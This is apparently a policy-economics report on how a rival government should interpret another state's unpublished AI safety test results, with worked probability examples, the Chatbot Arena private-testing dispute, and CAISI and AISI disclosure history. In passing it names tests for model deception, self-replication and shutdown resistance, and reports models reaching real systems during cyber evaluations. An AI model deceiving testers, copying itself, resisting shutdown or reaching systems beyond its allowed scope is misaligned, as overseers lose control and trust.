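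The timing of outside news also matters. In *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) studied firms that expect public news related to their own. Bad market news can trigger an immediate release, while good news slows releases down, because a firm can't take back a disclosure. Acharya's summary of the paper explains that a firm that publishes early gives up the chance that the public news will lift its price further, and that there can be a period before the news when firms disclose nothing voluntarily.

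Similarly, if A knows that B's institute will publish an evaluation of a comparable model next month, A may hold back even a fairly good result until it sees how that evaluation turns out. B would then learn less from A's silence during that month than from its silence in an ordinary month.

B might instead learn something about A's testing. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, gives each investor some chance of finding out whether the firm has received information, and shows that the threshold falls steadily as that chance rises. His investors bid for the firm in an auction, but a simpler version shows the effect for A. Suppose that at q = 0.75, B has an even chance of discovering whether A has a finding. If A hides a result, it now risks B knowing that it is hiding one. The threshold drops from 0.33 to about 0.23, so A publishes more even though B's spying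 fails half the time.

### Every reason for silence as a cost

A may be silent because it has no result, because its secrecy rules forbid publication, or because publishing would harm it. Economists long treated missing information and costly disclosure as rival explanations for silence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines them by giving each sender a disclosure cost that the reader can't observe. The sender discloses if its result, minus the cost, is at least as good as the rating it would get for staying silent.

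If the disclosure cost is always zero, the result is unraveling. If it is fixed and positive, the result is Verrecchia's 1983 model. If it is zero with probability q and infinite otherwise, the result is Dye's model, and the more general equation reduces to Jung and Kwon's. Here, a state that never ran the test is treated as having an infinite disclosure cost.

A state whose law forbids it to publish is in the same position, which is why q and d could be multiplied in the pass/fail test. The scheme also covers every case in which publishing is burdensome but possible.

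Bertomeu and colleagues allow the cost to depend on the result, which seems important for biological tests because the details of a failure are more useful to someone building a weapon than the details of a pass. A government might therefore withhold failures more often than passes without meaning to deceive anyone. B's estimate of the danger would rise just as it does when A is dishonest, because the effect of silence depends on how often A hides failures and how often it hides passes, not on why.

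Their framework also suggests an odd way for a state that has not run a test to show that it is not hiding a bad result. If senders can publicly spend money, there is a stable outcome in which every informed sender discloses and every uninformed one proves its ignorance by spending as much as an average result is worth. A sender with a bad result would not gain by copying this. But the spending uses up the whole benefit of being believed, so the uninformed sender ends up with nothing, and the authors doubt that managers would naturally settle on this outcome. A state might do the equivalent by holding a model back from release until it had run the test, which would set it back in a race with B.

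Models can also include the reader's own mistakes. In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), investors receive a noisy version of whatever the firm reports. When the only reason for silence is that the firm may have no information, there is still a single stable outcome, and more noise leads to more disclosure. A firm just above the disclosure threshold benefits from the noise because investors can't fully tell it apart from better firms. If B's analysts misread technical reports somewhat, A would therefore have more reason to publish a middling result. When disclosure has a cost, however, noise can produce two stable outcomes with different amounts of disclosure, and B would have to know which one it was in to interpret silence.

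The sharp threshold in Dye's model, below which managers never publish a result, fits real companies badly. Bertomeu and colleagues studied 19,060 yearly observations of American firms, comparing the firms' forecasts of earnings per share with what analysts had expected. The average forecast was better than expected by 0.21 standard deviations of earnings, so firms do lean towards good news. But the forecasts covered the whole range, including many bad surprises, and managers also often withheld mildly good news, which Dye's model rules out.

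The estimates imply that the cost of disclosing varies widely from case to case, with an average of 1.8 standard deviations and a spread of 4.0. The cost is therefore negative about a third of the time, when the manager gains by disclosing, for instance by avoiding a lawsuit. The rating of silence consistent with the data is only 0.11 standard deviations below what analysts expected. This rating is what a rational reader should infer, calculated from the firms' behaviour, and not a measurement of what investors actually thought.

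Nobody has comparable data for governments and their AI tests. But if A publishes as unevenly as these companies, B should expect it to publish some failures and hide some passes, so B can infer less from any one silence. Suppose that at q = 0.75, A publishes 40% of its failures and 80% of its passes. The weight of silence is then 1.75, and B's estimate rises from 20% to 30%. It would rise to 50% if A always hid failures and always published passes.

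## What changes when there are many possible tests?

A state that tests its model for several dangers can publish the passes and withhold the failures, and everything it publishes will be true. Researchers call this selective reporting. A rival can check each published result, but it can't see how many other tests the state ran.

Suppose there are six possible safety tests of A's model. Three check whether it helps people make biological weapons, make chemical weapons or break into computers. The others check whether it deceives its testers, copies itself to other machines or resists being shut down. B thinks the model has a 20% chance of failing each test and that there is a 75% chance A has run it (q = 0.75). For now, B treats the results of different tests as independent. A publishes passes and hides failures, and so far it has reported three passes.

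B can treat each of the three unreported tests as it would a single test. Silence has a weight of 4, so the chance of failure on each rises from 20% to 50%, and B expects 1.5 failures among the three. If B ignored the silence, it would expect 0.6. If it knew that A had run all six tests, it would expect 3, because A would have published any other pass. The table shows how the answer depends on q.

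| q | Failures B expects among the three unreported tests | Chance that A is hiding at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 100% |

At q = 0.75, the chance that A is hiding a failure on any one of the three tests is only 38%. B can therefore be fairly confident that A is hiding something without knowing what. That makes an accusation awkward, because A can deny hiding a failure on each test in turn, and each denial, taken alone, will probably be true.

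B is also more worried than it was at the start, even though all three published reports are passes. Before it saw any reports, B expected 1.2 failures across the six tests, and now it expects 1.5. Each test had a 60% chance of producing a published pass, so B expected 3.6 reports on average and got three. Each missing report adds half a failure to B's estimate, so A would have to publish at least four passes to leave B less worried than before.

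### Shin's model of picking what to show

The arithmetic for the six tests comes from a model of firms in Shin (2003), *Disclosures and Asset Returns*, which studies how share prices should behave when the people who release information care how the market reacts. Shin (2006), *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift*, goes through the same model step by step. A firm has a fixed number of independent projects, each of which succeeds with probability r. When the manager has to report, the manager knows the outcome of any given project with probability θ. The manager can choose which known outcomes to show investors but can't invent one.

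Shin first shows that investors can't trust the manager to disclose everything. Suppose A has three passes, two failures and one test it never ran, and B believes that A publishes every finding. If A publishes all five findings, B expects 2.2 failures. If A publishes only the three passes, B assumes that A never ran the other three tests and expects 0.6 failures. A would therefore hide the failures, so B's belief would be wrong.

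It is stable for the manager to disclose every success and no failures, which Shin calls the "sanitization strategy". Investors should then put the chance that an undisclosed project succeeds at

(r − θr) / (1 − θr)

The numerator is the probability that the project succeeds but the manager does not know it yet. The denominator is the probability that investors see no success reported, for whatever reason. With r = 0.8 and θ = 0.75, the result is 0.2/0.4, or 50%, as in the six-test example.

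Shin admits that this strategy is a caricature and that the model also has more complicated stable outcomes. But the model captures the basic problem that a sender with several results can look good by leaving some out.

Vague reports call for a similar discount. Jiang's Duke slides cover an earlier paper by Shin, from 1994, in which a manager may know only that the firm's value lies above or below certain levels. The manager reports the lower limits and leaves out the upper ones. Suppose A has a separate test for each grade on the five-point scale, showing whether the model is at least that safe, and announces that its model is at least a 3. At face value, that means a 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4. If B knew that A had run every test, it would conclude that the model was exactly a 3, as with Grossman's apples. If there were a 75% chance that A had run each test, there would be a 76% chance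 that the model was exactly a 3, and B's average estimate would be 3.3.

### Tests that come as a programme

The six-test example assumed that the results were unrelated and that A decided on each test separately. Both assumptions are unlikely to hold. No published paper found for this report works through other assumptions for states, so the calculations from here to the end of the next subsection extend the theory, using the same odds arithmetic as before.

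Suppose three tests measure nearly the same thing, such as whether the model can help somebody grow a pathogen, so the model would pass all three or fail all three. B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it would fail. A has published nothing about any of the tests.

As with a single test, the weight of silence depends on how often A would be silent about a model that would pass. With three tests, that happens only if A ran none of them. If A decides on each test independently, with a 75% chance of running it, the chance that it ran none is ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64. The weight is therefore 64, and B's estimate of the chance of failure rises from 20% to 94%.

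But governments seldom decide on tests one at a time. A state with the staff, laboratory and model access for one biological test has most of what it needs for the other two, and a state without them can't run any. Suppose there is a 75% chance that A has a programme that runs all three tests and a 25% chance that it has none. If the model would pass, the chance of total silence is now 1 in 4. The weight is 4 and B's estimate rises only to 50%, as it would for one test, so B learns nothing from silence on the other two.

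In both versions, q is 0.75 for every test. So two analysts in B could agree on how likely A is to have run each test and on how dangerous the model seemed beforehand, but one could put the chance of failure at 50% and the other at 94% because they disagree about how A organises its testing.

Even a small chance that the tests come as a package weakens the inference a lot. If B thinks there is a 10% chance that A decides on all three tests together, and that it otherwise decides on each separately, the weight falls from 64 to about 26. Adding more similar tests to B's list could never raise it above 40, because there would always be a 2.5% chance that A had no programme at all. A long list of missing reports may therefore be little stronger as evidence than a single missing report.

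### Why one report can make other silences worse

A published result shows that A has people who run tests. That makes it more likely that they ran others, so A's silence about other possible tests looks more suspicious.

Suppose B thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that A has a serious programme, which runs any given test with 95% probability, and a 1 in 4 chance that it has a token one, which does so with 15% probability. The overall probability that A has run a given test, q, is still 0.75. One test measures help with hacking and another measures help with biological weapons. Their results are unrelated, each has a 20% chance of failure, and B expects A to publish every pass.

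If A publishes a pass on the hacking test, B becomes 95% sure that the programme is serious and 91% sure that A ran the biological test. A's silence about biology then raises B's estimate of the chance of failure on the biological test to 74%. If A publishes nothing about hacking either, B is only 51% sure that A ran the biological test, and its estimate of the chance of failure on that test rises only to 34%.

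If A passed the hacking test and failed the biological one, publishing the pass lowers B's estimate of the chance that A failed on hacking from 34% to zero, but raises its estimate for biology from 34% to 74%. B then expects slightly more failures in total than if A had said nothing. A would do better to withhold the pass as well, at least until B came to expect this.

Shin uses a similar effect to explain why share prices tend to keep rising after good earnings news. Investors who don't know how much the manager knows take a success as a sign that more information is reaching the firm than they had thought, and dull results as a sign that less is. Shin draws conclusions about how much the share price will move later, not about whether the manager should stay silent.

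A has a stronger reason to say nothing if its programme runs either every test or none. Suppose there are three tests with independent results, each with a 20% chance of failure, and a 75% chance that A has a programme that runs all three. Once A publishes one pass, B knows that A also ran the other two. By the unraveling argument, B then counts any missing result as a failure.

Of every 1,000 states in this position, 384 have a programme and pass all three tests, and they publish. Suppose the other 616 stay silent. They have about 600 failures between them, so B expects 0.97 failures from a silent state. If a state with two passes and one failure published its passes, B would estimate exactly one failure, so the state does slightly better by staying silent. States with worse results have even more reason to stay silent.

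B therefore sees either a perfect record or no record. Of the 616 silent states, 250 have no programme and 288 have passed two tests out of three. This changes once B is more than about 78% sure that A has a programme. Silence then counts against A more than one failure would, so a state with two passes does better by publishing them.

Accounting scholars have studied smaller versions of this problem. Pae (2005), in *Selective disclosures in the presence of uncertainty about information endowment*, studies a manager who may hold no signals, one or two. Investors who see one signal still have to judge whether the manager has another. In *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman and colleagues, 2014), the manager can also choose when to disclose. If the manager would disclose even a fairly poor result, a missing result must be very poor if the manager has it, but the manager is also less likely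 to have it. Guttman and colleagues argue that the second effect always outweighs the first. One result is that investors respond better to a later disclosure.

Einhorn and Ziv (2007), in *Unbalanced Information and the Interaction between Information Acquisition, Operating Activities, and Voluntary Disclosure*, found a different reason why revealing that you had information can hurt you. A manager splits resources between two divisions and may later receive a performance measure that favours one of them. A manager who expects to receive the measure has an incentive to put too much into that division so that the measure will look good. Investors can't see the split, but when the manager discloses the measure, they learn that the manager had it and infer that the resources were badly divided. Managers therefore disclose less.

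A could likewise train a model to do well on the tests it expects to publish and neglect dangers that nobody measures. B could then infer from a good score both that A tests its models and that A had a reason to neglect everything the test leaves out.

### When the list has no end

So far B has known the full list of possible tests. In Shin's model, too, the number of projects is fixed, so a firm that shows that every project succeeded leaves no doubt about its results. But AI testers can always think of another danger to test for, or split one test into several, so no list of tests is final.

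Shaofei Jiang's *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* studies disclosure when the amount of evidence has no upper limit. (The Jiang who wrote the Duke slides is a different person.) The main example is a hedge fund that trades its own money before taking on outside investors, then shows them its weekly returns. The investors don't know when trading began. The fund can leave out the early weeks, but it can't remove a bad week from the middle. However long a record it shows, there may have been a longer one, so investors always have some reason to be sceptical.

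A would be in the same position if an auditor tested its model every month and A could choose the month from which to start publishing. Suppose each test is right three times out of four about whether the model is safe, and B initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is unsafe. A publishes the results from the last two months, which are both passes. If B takes both at face value, its estimate falls to about 3%.

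Jiang's formula takes into account the results that A may have cut off. After A shows two straight passes, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 4% if B expects a full series to contain one test on average, 11% if B expects nine, and 49% if B expects 99. In the last case, the two passes leave B much more worried than before. A safe model would probably have passed about three quarters of 99 tests, so A could have shown a much better record than two passes.

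As the expected amount of evidence grows without limit, the sender's rating falls towards the worst possible one, whatever it discloses. Jiang writes that the receiver's scepticism becomes "overwhelming". If a state has a large and well-known testing programme, B will expect so much evidence from it that a short report will look like an admission of bad findings.

Jiang also found that senders sometimes include early bad results that they could have left out. If B expects nine tests on average, a state whose record is a failure followed by two passes publishes all three, and B rates it the same as if it had shown only the passes. If every state with those two passes showed only the passes, B would rate those states so low that some would do better by showing their whole record. So a failure at the start of a published series doesn't prove that A publishes everything.

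### Running the same test again

A can also repeat one test and choose which results to publish. Results vary because models don't give the same answer every time and testers differ in skill. Suppose a dangerous model passes a single run by luck 30% of the time, and a safe model passes 90% of the time. If B knows that A ran the test only once, a published pass lowers B's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 8%.

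If A ran the test five times and published one pass, the report is much weaker evidence. A dangerous model has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five runs, and a safe model is almost certain to. The chance that the model is dangerous therefore falls only to 17%. B could confirm that the published run took place exactly as A described it, but would still need to know how many other runs there were.

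### Private models on a public leaderboard

A 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena showed how this can work with real AI models. LMArena runs this public ranking, in which users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model, giving more credit for beating strong opponents. The scores measure which answers people prefer, not safety. But developers could have several versions tested privately while the public saw a score for only one, which put them in a position close to A's.

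In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To look for private testing, they collected a sample of contests from the site between January and March 2025 and counted the unreleased models they could trace to each developer. Meta had 27 in the weeks before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. The team found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. According to the paper's conference abstract, one provider tested 27 private variants and then made one model public, which took second place.

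The team couldn't see the scores of other developers' private models, so it tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of one of its own models, Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. The team also submitted two different versions of a larger model that had looked about equally good in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In both cases, a developer that could withdraw the lower score would have gained several places, in the first case by luck alone.

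The possible gain grows with the number of versions. If the margins in the experiment are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above its true level on average. Singh and colleagues also estimated the gain by simulation, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points for ten versions in the summary and about 50 points for twenty in the main text.

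LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected much of this. It said the 100-point figure came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, and that LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It argued that any gain shrinks towards zero as users vote on the released model. It also said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. Most of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI.

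LMArena also pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that publishes the higher of the two scores still gains from that noise. The argument about new votes is better. Once a model is public, the developer can't select which votes count, so later votes will correct a lucky score.

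However, new votes don't reveal the scores that developers withheld. LMArena's first reply stressed that it published only the score of the model that a developer released. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that this missed the most interesting point, because the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how well the developers were doing. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

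LMArena adopted a milder remedy. Its policy, updated in September (LMArena, 2025), still lets developers test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If a version later becomes public, LMArena marks its score "preliminary" until enough new votes have come in. The leaderboard lists only publicly available models, so the scores of abandoned versions stay private.

B could do something similar by rerunning A's published tests on the released model. That would expose a lucky pass, but B wouldn't learn about other versions that A had tested and not released. A version that failed a biological-weapons test could still be running inside one of A's laboratories.

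## How can a rival estimate what another state has tested?

Every calculation so far has needed q, B's belief about A's testing, which can be far from what A has actually done. The value of q matters to A because some values lead B to interpret A's silence much more harshly than others do.

### What it means to expect more evidence

With a single test, the reader with the higher q is harsher. With several tests, it is less clear which reader expects more, since one may think that A ran many hacking tests and another that it ran many biological ones. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) gives a definition of "expects more" that works for any number of tests.

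One way to compare two readers' estimates of what a state has tested starts from which states can pass for others. A state with a pass and a failure can withhold the failure and look like a state that has only the pass. A state that has only the pass can't do the reverse, because it has no failure to show. Reader F expects more evidence than reader G if, whenever a state with findings t could pass for a state with findings t′, F thinks t is at least as likely relative to t′ as G does. In symbols, f(t)/f(t′) ≥ g(t)/g(t′) for every such pair, where f and g are the probabilities that F and G assign to each set of findings.

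Suppose there is one test, and F puts q, the probability of a finding, at 0.9 while G puts it at 0.5. F thinks a finding is nine times as likely as no finding, and G thinks the two are equally likely. If they agree about how dangerous the model is, F's odds of a pass against no finding are nine times G's, and the same is true of a failure. F therefore expects more evidence than G.

Rappoport proved that a reader who expects more evidence judges the sender at least as harshly as one who expects less, whatever message the sender sends. This holds whatever the reader cares about. B's health ministry might respond to A's silence by buying vaccines and its defence ministry by raising an alert, but neither would respond less strongly if it expected more evidence. The converse also holds, provided both readers think the same set of findings possible. If reader F is at least as harsh as reader G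 after every message, for every set of preferences they might share, then F must expect at least as much evidence as G, in the same sense.

The theorem covers the stable outcome that is best for the reader, and it assumes that the sender always wants to be judged as favourably as possible. Rappoport reports that the analysis can easily be adapted to a sender who might want the opposite, which matters for a state whose motives are unclear. The theorem also assumes that the reader's opinion of an untested model stays the same. If B learns that A mainly tests the models A is worried about, B will think better of A's untested models, and the theorem no longer determines which way B's judgement moves.

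An analyst who expects a state to have run more tests on average is not always more suspicious that it is hiding a failure. Suppose there are two possible tests, each with an independent 20% chance of failure, and A publishes passes and hides failures. One analyst in B puts the chances that A ran neither, one or both at 30%, 30% and 40%, so she expects 1.1 tests. Her colleague puts them at 20%, 40% and 40%, so he expects 1.2. If A publishes nothing, he puts the chance that A is hiding a failure at 32%, and she puts it at 20%. If A publishes a single pass, he puts that chance at 29%, and she puts it at 35%. A can hide a failure behind a single pass only if it ran both tests, and she thinks A was more likely to run both than one, while he thinks the two were equally likely.

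Rappoport connects the theorem to the "CSI effect", named after the television series. A study he cites found that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same evidence. If a juror expects DNA results in every case, a prosecutor who presents none seems to be hiding something.

In Rappoport's model, a sender does better with every reader if readers think it more likely that the sender always publishes everything. At q = 0.75, if B is sure that A hides its failures, silence raises B's estimate of failure from 20% to 50%. If B thinks there is an even chance that A would publish a failure, silence raises the estimate only to 38%.

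### The distrustful reader

A therefore prefers B to think it has tested less, whatever it has actually tested. A state that has tested nothing suffers most from a suspicious rival, because it has no passing result to publish and, as in Dye's model, cannot prove that it has no result.

A could try to show that it lacked the means to run a test. If B finds no trace of the volunteers, laboratory or ethical review behind a trial with novices, it can reasonably lower its q for that kind of test. But one engineer can put a set of written questions about pathogens to a model in an afternoon and leave no trace outside the building. A could therefore most plausibly deny having run the expensive tests, which B was already least likely to assume it had run.

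Distrust can raise or lower q. Officials in B who think A is secretive will assume that it has tested widely and kept the results secret, while those who think it is careless should assume that it hasn't tested much. Silence should alarm an official who is 90% sure that A ran the test much more than one who is 50% sure. Carelessness may be a good reason to start with a higher estimate of the danger, but an official who argues that A neglects safety testing weakens any claim that its silence hides a failure.

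### Can A gain by hiding its inventory?

A prefers B to think that A has tested less, so keeping the test inventory secret helps A when it has something to hide. To find the overall effect of secrecy, we can take 100 states in A's position, with q at 0.75 and a 20% chance of failure, and compare B's estimate of failure when it can see a complete inventory with its estimate when it can't.

| What A did | States in 100 | B's estimate, inventory hidden | B's estimate, inventory open |
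|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the test, passed, published | 60 | 0% | 0% |
| Ran the test, failed, stayed silent | 15 | 50% | 100% |
| Never ran the test | 25 | 50% | 20% |

Hiding the inventory lowers B's estimate from 100% to 50% for the 15 states with a failure and raises it from 20% to 50% for the 25 untested states. The total decrease (15 × 50 points) equals the total increase (25 × 30 points), so the average estimate across all 100 states is 20% whether or not the inventory is hidden, as it must be if B updates correctly.

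So a state that chose its policy before it knew any results, and cared only about B's average estimate, would gain nothing from secrecy. It might still gain if B acts only once its estimate reaches a high threshold, but secrecy can backfire if the threshold is low. Suppose B imposes export controls once its estimate reaches 60%. If the inventory is hidden, B never imposes them, and if it is open, B does so in 15 cases out of 100. If B's threshold is 40% instead, B imposes controls in 40 cases out of 100 when the inventory is hidden and still only 15 when it is open.

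A might prefer to show B its testing records when it hasn't run a test and withhold them when it has found a failure. B would then take withheld records as a sign of failure. But A can't carry out this plan anyway, because B has no way of knowing that the records are complete. A can prove only that it did run a test, and each such proof makes B more suspicious about the missing result. Even a state with nothing to hide therefore has little reason to publish a list of its tests without the results.

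### When A and B start from different beliefs

The gains and losses balance only if A and B agree about the chances at the start, and rival governments usually don't. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) found that when two people, Anne and Bob, start with different beliefs, Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's average estimate closer to her own starting one. She thinks she is right, so she expects more facts to help Bob see it. The result requires one person to be more optimistic in a strict sense, and the evidence to point consistently up or down (*Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, 2022). Both conditions always hold when the only possibilities are pass and fail.

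This result makes openness attractive to a confident state. Suppose A thinks its model has a 5% chance of failing, B thinks 20%, and both put q at 0.75. If A hides its inventory, it should expect B's estimate to average 14%. If A could open the inventory, it should expect an average of 9%, since most of the models that B worries about would turn out to have passed or to be untested. A state that privately put the chance of failure at 40% would expect B's estimate to average 28% if it hid the inventory and 35% if it opened it. So if an inspector could certify the list, A's refusal to let the inspector in would be some evidence that A's own officials are worried, although a state with military secrets has other reasons to refuse.

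A and B may also disagree about how much A tests. Suppose both accept the 20%, but A tests half its models and B thinks it tests 90% of them. A stays silent about 60 models in 100, and B puts each of those at 71%. B's estimate averages 43% over all of A's models, more than double the true figure. In the reverse case, where A tests 90% of its models and B thinks it tests half, B's estimate averages only 9%. Secrecy therefore hurts a state whose rival overestimates its testing and helps one whose rival underestimates it. B can't tell from A's silences alone whether it is overestimating or underestimating A's testing.

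A can also make mistakes, because it has to guess B's q when deciding what to publish. With results spread evenly from 0 to 1, if A thinks B's q is 0.5, it expects silence to earn a rating of 0.41, so it withholds a result of 0.35. But if B's q is really 0.9, B rates the silence at 0.24, which is lower than the 0.35 A would have earned by publishing. If A instead thinks B's q is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, it publishes a result of 0.3 when silence would have earned 0.41.

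### What the American government has shown

A real rival has to estimate these values rather than assume them, and the best place to start is what governments have published. For an analyst in Beijing, the main source on American civilian testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The department gave the centre that name in June 2025 and published a list of its duties. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, these included leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyber attacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessing both American and adversaries' systems.

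CAISI's reports show some of what it has tested, whereas a mandate shows only what an office should test. In September 2025, CAISI published a study that found security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In November, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. It judged the model the most capable from China at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. A report on DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026.

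Four days later, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The announcement did not list the evaluations, and the three reports on Chinese models can account for only a few of them.

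That total is the closest any of these offices has come to disclosing how much it has left unpublished, but a rival can learn less from it than it seems. Suppose state A announces 40 evaluations, and rival B counts 20 models and six kinds of danger, which makes 120 possible combinations. If each evaluation covered one danger in one model and A never repeated itself, A has tested a third of the combinations. If each evaluation covered all six dangers, A could have tested everything. Suppose also that A publishes every pass. In the first case, silence on any one combination would be 1.5 times as likely if the model would fail that test as if it would pass. In the second, if A did test everything, silence would mean that the model had failed.

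It then became harder to tell what the United States had tested. On 2 June, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed several agencies, including the National Security Agency, to create a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber attacks. The agencies are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Companies may volunteer their most capable models for inspection up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners.

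A week later, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies put the order into effect. The article also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The same people said that CAISI kept evaluating models internally and that the White House had it take down the announcement about the three companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* likewise dates the removal to May and the stop on reports to June. NIST's e-mail bulletins had already sent out copies of the announcement, so the count of 40 stayed in circulation, and the attempt to remove it showed that someone in Washington did not want it public.

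Such an instruction lowers d, the chance that A publishes a pass, and leaves q unchanged. If CAISI publishes nothing about American models, whatever it finds, its silence on any one of them has a weight of 1. A Chinese analyst who knew only that the reports had stopped might suspect an alarming result, but one who also knew of a general halt should attribute the silence to the halt.

The halt was not complete. On 23 July, CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that required a working attack on the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. The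 testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities.

Like the three before it, this report is about a Chinese model, with American models as an unnamed comparison group. Even so, Beijing could learn from it that American testers run these cyber tests on American models. The report also published high scores for the American models, which count here as failures. Washington presumably did not mind, because the same scores show that the United States is ahead. In cyber, then, American silence is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. A high score in biological weapons would bring no such prestige, so the United States may not publish those results as readily.

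American politicians have had trouble interpreting their own government's silence. In June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why it had blocked the reports and removed the documents. He had also seen reports that CAISI no longer published anything on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and he asked whether it would test future models for them at all. Like B, he could not tell whether a test had never been run or its result had been withheld, even though he sits in the legislature that funds the testers.

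Other members of Congress objected to "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration settled its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. The government itself may know little about the models companies have not released. Senator Jim Banks asked the Treasury to improve its view of these models after several incidents involving them, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

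By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* reported that it had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The small budget is one of the few public facts that should lower a reader's q. Ten million dollars covers many rounds of written questions but few laboratory trials with novices, so q should fall mostly for the expensive tests.

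New test materials are evidence in the other direction. In October, Scale AI published 600 chemistry questions that it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the questions measure how much a model helps with chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses, and that Scale ran them on about 30 leading models. Scale, rather than the government, published the results. The questions give the government another way to test for chemical risks, so a reader should raise q a little for such tests.

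### Britain, the international network and China

Britain's AI Security Institute has been more forthcoming about its plans. In a study of models that anybody can download, it gave cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and said it had chosen them as candidates for the strongest such model at the time. It said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis once Moonshot released the model's weights, the files needed to run it, so a reader could be nearly certain of that test before it took place. The study also cites internal tests from 2025, so the institute had held some results for months before choosing to mention them publicly.

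The institutes also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, but not China. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reported, completed its first guidance on good testing practice. Shared guidance makes it more likely that each member can run a given kind of test, but it does not show which members have run one, or on what.

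China set up its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025 by linking existing research bodies instead of founding a new testing office. That July, one of them, Shanghai AI Laboratory, published a broad risk assessment covering seven areas, including cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The laboratory found that no model had crossed its red lines, but it could not rule out that most had passed its early-warning line on biology and chemistry. An American analyst learns from this that a Chinese laboratory with state backing tests for biological dangers, which raises q. The laboratory also published a result that was not entirely reassuring, which makes its silences less suspicious.

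Counting publications, whether two from one laboratory or ten from CAISI, is a poor way to judge whether the United States or China is more secretive, because most of the English-language record is American and British. Before treating a missing Chinese report as a sign of concealment, an analyst in Washington would have to search Chinese-language sources, including technical standards and company papers, where the result may already be published.

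### What companies reveal

Most of the testing that interests a rival happens inside companies. When a large developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports some of the tests it ran and their results. For a foreign reader, the card settles q for each test it reports and raises q for similar tests on the company's next model. But the company chooses which tests to report, and a reader can't count the ones it left out.

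The full records can be very large. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Many of the runs were probably repeated attempts at the same tasks, so there were far fewer distinct tests. But a reader who knows that a company holds this many records has reason to expect a lot of evidence from it, and to treat a few favourable pages with the scepticism that Jiang described for senders with long private histories.

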